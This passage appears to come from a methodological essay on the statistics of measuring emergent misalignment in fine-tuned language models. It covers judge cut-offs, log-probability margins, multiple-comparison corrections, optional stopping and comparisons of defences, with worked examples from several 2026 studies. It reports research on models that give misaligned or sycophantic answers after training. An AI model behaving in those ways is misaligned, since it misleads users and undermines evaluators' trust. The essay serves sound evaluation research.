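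One can also make the judge's scores finer, as Domingues and colleagues do, by averaging all the numbers the judge could write, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. A judge that assigns 55% probability to 30 and 45% to 20 would usually write 30, which counts as aligned, but the weighted score is 25.5, which counts as misaligned. The cut-off remains, but scores no longer cluster next to it.

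This method works only if the judge produces each score as one token, the unit in which a model writes text. Nadaf tested it and found that the Qwen judge writes scores digit by digit, so a coherence score of 85 would have been read as 8. The coherence filter would then have rejected every answer without an error message.

### Moving the cut-off

Domingues and colleagues cite work by Gupta and colleagues in which the misalignment rate of the same answers shifted substantially under other judges or cut-offs. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, measured how much the cut-off alone matters for a change in the rate. They studied consistency training, a group of methods that teach a model to give similar outputs across related prompts or repeated samples. Starting from models with emergent misalignment, they took about 509,000 scores from GPT-4o and recomputed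 the effect of the training at five cut-offs, without running the judge again:

| Alignment cut-off | Average change in misalignment rate | Runs with a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.6 points | 74 of 75 |
| 25 or 30 | −4.3 points | 73 of 75 |
| 35 or 40 | −6.7 points | 72 of 75 |

The effect has the same direction at every cut-off, but its size quadruples from the lowest to the highest. Cut-offs of 25 and 30 give the same result, as do 35 and 40, so this judge evidently also tends to give scores that are multiples of ten. At the usual cut-off of 30, answers scoring below 20 contribute 1.6 points of the effect and answers scoring exactly 20 contribute 2.7. Including answers scoring exactly 30 would add another 2.4 points.

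A study can change its result substantially by counting answers that score "30 or below" as misaligned instead of those "below 30". *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that scores misalignment instead of alignment, and counts scores of 70 or more, which is equivalent to 30 or below on the usual scale.

Africa and Mani conclude from the growing effect that consistency training mainly removes borderline answers. They may be right, but a higher cut-off also counts more answers as misaligned before training, so a method that removed the same proportion of answers at every score would show the same pattern. The 75 runs also started from only 20 models. If one of these models had an unusually high measured rate by chance, every run from it would look like an improvement.

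### Log-probability measures

Nadaf's log-probability margin avoids both sampling and the judge. It compares two prepared continuations of similar length for each prompt, and is the average over prompts of

ln P(misaligned continuation) − ln P(aligned continuation).

The log-probability of a misaligned text varies continuously, so it can reveal a change in a model that has never given a misaligned answer. It can also change enormously without affecting behaviour. Suppose training raises the log-probability from −230 to −200. The text becomes about ten trillion (e³⁰) times as probable, but its probability is still only e⁻²⁰⁰, so nobody will ever see the model write it.

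In Nadaf's data, training on bad data from four domains raised the log-probability of the misaligned continuations by 128 nats (units of natural logarithm), and 26.9% of the model's answers were misaligned. Training on harmless data from four domains raised it by 115 nats, and 1.0% of answers were misaligned. A model whose training schedule put harmless data last had a rise of 112 nats, and none of its 670 answers were misaligned. Most of the rise was therefore not caused by the bad data, and a margin is hard to interpret without a control trained on harmless data.

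The result can also depend on whether one uses the full margin or only half of it. Nadaf tested whether training on four bad domains together had a larger effect than adding up the weight changes from four separate trainings. Measured on the misaligned continuations alone, the effect of joint training was larger by 12.6 nats (95% interval 9.3 to 16.0). Measured on the full margin, it was smaller by 9.2 nats (5.4 to 12.9), because joint training had also made the aligned continuations more probable. Both results reached the highest significance the test could show. Nadaf chose the first measure before the run and published both, which is the right procedure, but a reader who sees only one result would draw a conclusion that the other contradicts.

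### Twenty comparisons

With 20 independent comparisons between arms that do not differ, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

When true rates are near zero, the risk depends on the test. With 300 answers per arm and true rates of 1%, it is 61% for the pooled z-test and 21% for the more conservative Fisher's exact test. Comparisons that share a baseline are not independent, because a baseline that happens to have no misaligned answers makes every other arm look worse.

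Three corrections are common. For m comparisons:

- Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most 0.05/m from every comparison. The chance of even one false positive then stays below 5%.
- Holm gives the same guarantee with a little more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure.
- Benjamini-Hochberg sorts the p-values and finds the largest rank i at which the p-value is at most i · 0.05/m. It accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. On average, no more than 5% of the accepted results are then false, provided that the tests are independent or positively related.

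Africa and Mani tested seven training methods on four kinds of misbehaviour, which makes 28 comparisons. Thirteen had p-values below 0.05. Six remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the limit to 0.00179. The same number remain significant with Holm's method, because the seventh-smallest p-value is 0.0059 and its limit is 0.0023. Twelve would remain significant with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, because the twelfth-smallest p-value is 0.019 and its limit is 0.021.

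Papers do not always apply the correction they name. Schreiber and Goldstein report that after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, the average score detects six effects in 23 comparisons and the proportion five, so the two measures agree on 22. But of the seven significant p-values they print for the average, six are below 0.001 and one is 0.010. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps all seven, because its limit for the seventh is 0.015, while Bonferroni and Holm keep only six. The one comparison on which the measures disagree also fits Bonferroni, since its limit of 0.0022 lies between the p-value for the average (below 0.001) and the one for the proportion (0.003). The two measures probably agree somewhat better than the paper reports after correction.

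### What a correction costs near zero

If one arm has no misaligned answers, each additional one in the other arm roughly halves Fisher's p-value. A stricter limit therefore costs a few more events. With 300 answers per arm and a Bonferroni correction:

| Comparisons | Limit for p | Events needed against none | Detection floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 8 | 3.4% |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 10 | 4.1% |
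| 28 | 0.00179 | 11 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 12 | 4.9% |

Ten events against none give a p-value of 0.00181, just above the significance limit for 28 comparisons. Making 28 comparisons instead of one nearly doubles the smallest rate that an experiment can reliably detect.

Bakman and colleagues fine-tuned four models on three sets of harmless data and asked each of the twelve fine-tuned models the eight standard questions 50 times. The fine-tuned models had misalignment rates of 0% to 2.0%, compared with 0% to 0.2% for the four original models. Three of the twelve have Fisher p-values below 0.05 against their original model: two gave about 6 misaligned answers against none (p = 0.031), and one gave 8 against none (p = 0.0075). None of the three differences is significant after a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold to 0.0042, or after a Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

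The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary here because it also counts comparisons with too few events ever to be significant. Robert Tarone's 1990 correction instead uses a threshold of 0.05/K, where K is the smallest number for which no more than K comparisons could reach 0.05/K. Only two comparisons have enough events (eight in total) to reach 0.025, so K is 2. The p-value for 8 against 0 is well below 0.025.

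A single test on the totals has even more power to detect whether this kind of fine-tuning has any effect. The twelve fine-tuned models gave about 46 misaligned answers out of 4,800, and the four original models gave 1 out of 1,600 (p < 0.0001). Bakman and colleagues say they saw no substantial increase on these questions, which is fair for rates of at most 2%, but the totals suggest a small one. All these p-values overstate the evidence because they assume the answers are independent, although the answers come from only eight questions.

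Researchers also have to decide which tests to group when correcting for multiple comparisons. Nadaf's rule is that a correction should cover any group of tests from which a researcher could have picked the best result, and that a single hypothesis fixed in advance needs no correction. Nadaf therefore corrected across 17 interventions compared with the same misaligned model, but not across separate experiments. This is sensible if the researcher chooses the groups before seeing the results, since correcting across fewer tests makes every result look stronger.

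### Choosing the analysis afterwards

A paper that reports only one test can still have a multiplicity problem. Three versions of the rate (filtered, joint and unfiltered), five alignment cut-offs and two significance tests give 30 ways to analyse the same answers. If the researcher reports only the most significant result, the chance of a false positive is well above 5%, though lower than with 30 independent tests because the results are strongly correlated.

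The cut-off can be enough. Suppose that arm A has seven answers scoring below 50, with scores of 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, 30 and 40, and that arm B has two, both scoring 30. With 300 answers per arm, the pooled z-test gives:

| Cut-off | Misaligned, A and B | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 1 and 0 | 0.32 |
| Below 30 | 4 and 0 | 0.045 |
| Below 40 | 6 and 2 | 0.15 |

Someone who tried all three cut-offs could correctly present the middle row as the standard one, and readers couldn't tell that it was also the only one that gave the desired result. Writing down the filter, cut-off, test and number of answers beforehand solves this. The other rows are still worth publishing to show how much the result depends on the choice of cut-off.

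### Adding answers until p falls below 0.05

A researcher who finds 3 misaligned answers against 0, a pooled p-value of 0.08, may want to collect another hundred answers. If the researcher would have stopped at 4 against 0, the extra sampling raises the probability of a false positive.

The coin-toss argument behind the six-events rule shows how fast false positives accumulate with repeated testing. Suppose two models have the same low misalignment rate, and a researcher adds answers to both arms at the same pace and runs a test after every misaligned answer. The pooled z-test can first reject at four events in total, and does so in 12.5% of experiments. By 16 events, which takes about 800 answers per arm at a true rate of 1%, the z-test has rejected at least once in 21% of experiments, and Fisher's test in about 8%. Both figures continue to rise, so a researcher who kept testing indefinitely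 would eventually get a significant result from two models with the same misalignment rate.

Collecting more answers is fine if the decision to do so does not depend on which arm is ahead. A researcher can fix the number of answers in advance, or plan two tests and require a p-value below 0.025 from each. When rates are near zero, another good rule is to sample both arms equally until they have, say, 12 misaligned answers between them, or until the budget runs out. Neither condition depends on how the misaligned answers split between the arms, so the final p-value is valid. This rule also guarantees enough misaligned answers for a useful test, unless the budget runs out first.

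### "Significant" and "not significant" may not differ

Suppose a baseline model gives 0 misaligned answers out of 300, model X gives 4 and model Y gives 3. By the pooled z-test, X differs significantly from the baseline (p = 0.045) and Y does not (p = 0.08). But X and Y differ by only one answer, so these results are weak evidence that X became misaligned while Y stayed safe, or that Y's training method is better.

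The right test compares models X and Y directly. It doesn't need the baseline, which both models share and which cancels out of the difference. For counts of 4 and 3, the pooled z-test gives a p-value of 0.70 and Fisher's test gives 1.00. The Newcombe interval for the difference runs from −1.7 to 2.5 percentage points.

It does not cancel if each model has its own baseline. The researcher then has to compare the two changes, d₁ and d₂, with

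z = (d₁ − d₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

For example, one defence might lower the number of misaligned answers from 12 of 300 to 3 (p = 0.02), and another, on a different model, from 12 of 300 to 5 (p = 0.09). The changes are −3.0 and −2.3 percentage points, with standard errors of 1.27 and 1.35. The difference between the changes has a z of 0.36 and a p-value of 0.72, so there is no evidence that the first defence works better. The formula is unreliable with very small counts, but this difference is so far from significant that another method would lead to the same conclusion.

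Africa and Mani nearly make this mistake. They found that consistency training often made models more sycophantic, meaning more willing to agree with a user's wrong answer. To find out why, they added a control that trained each model on its own most likely answers, without selecting among several. Self-Confidence, a method that uses selection, reduced sycophancy in only 4 of 27 runs (p = 0.0003), while the control reduced it in 6 of 20 (p = 0.12). They take this difference as evidence that selection causes the increase in sycophancy.

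Comparing 4 of 27 with 6 of 20 gives a Fisher p-value of about 0.3. Africa and Mani also ran direct tests on the size of the change, paired by model and seed. The p-values were 0.042 for one method, 0.062 for Self-Confidence and above 0.17 for two others. None of these would be significant after correcting for the number of methods. Africa and Mani acknowledge that the paired comparisons have little power. Selection may therefore well matter, but the direct evidence for it is much weaker than the contrast between 0.0003 and 0.12 makes it seem.

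A definition can introduce the same error. To find out when training should stop, Schreiber and Goldstein look for the last saved version of a model at which insecure and secure training do not differ significantly, and call it safe. A version with a p-value of 0.06 would count as safe, and more versions would count as safe in a smaller evaluation. Testing several versions increases the risk of this error. If a test has 80% power at each of three misaligned versions and the results are independent, at least one version would pass as safe in about half of all searches. Calling a version safe requires an equivalence or non-inferiority test with a margin fixed in advance. To show that a later version is worse than an earlier one, researchers need to compare the two directly.
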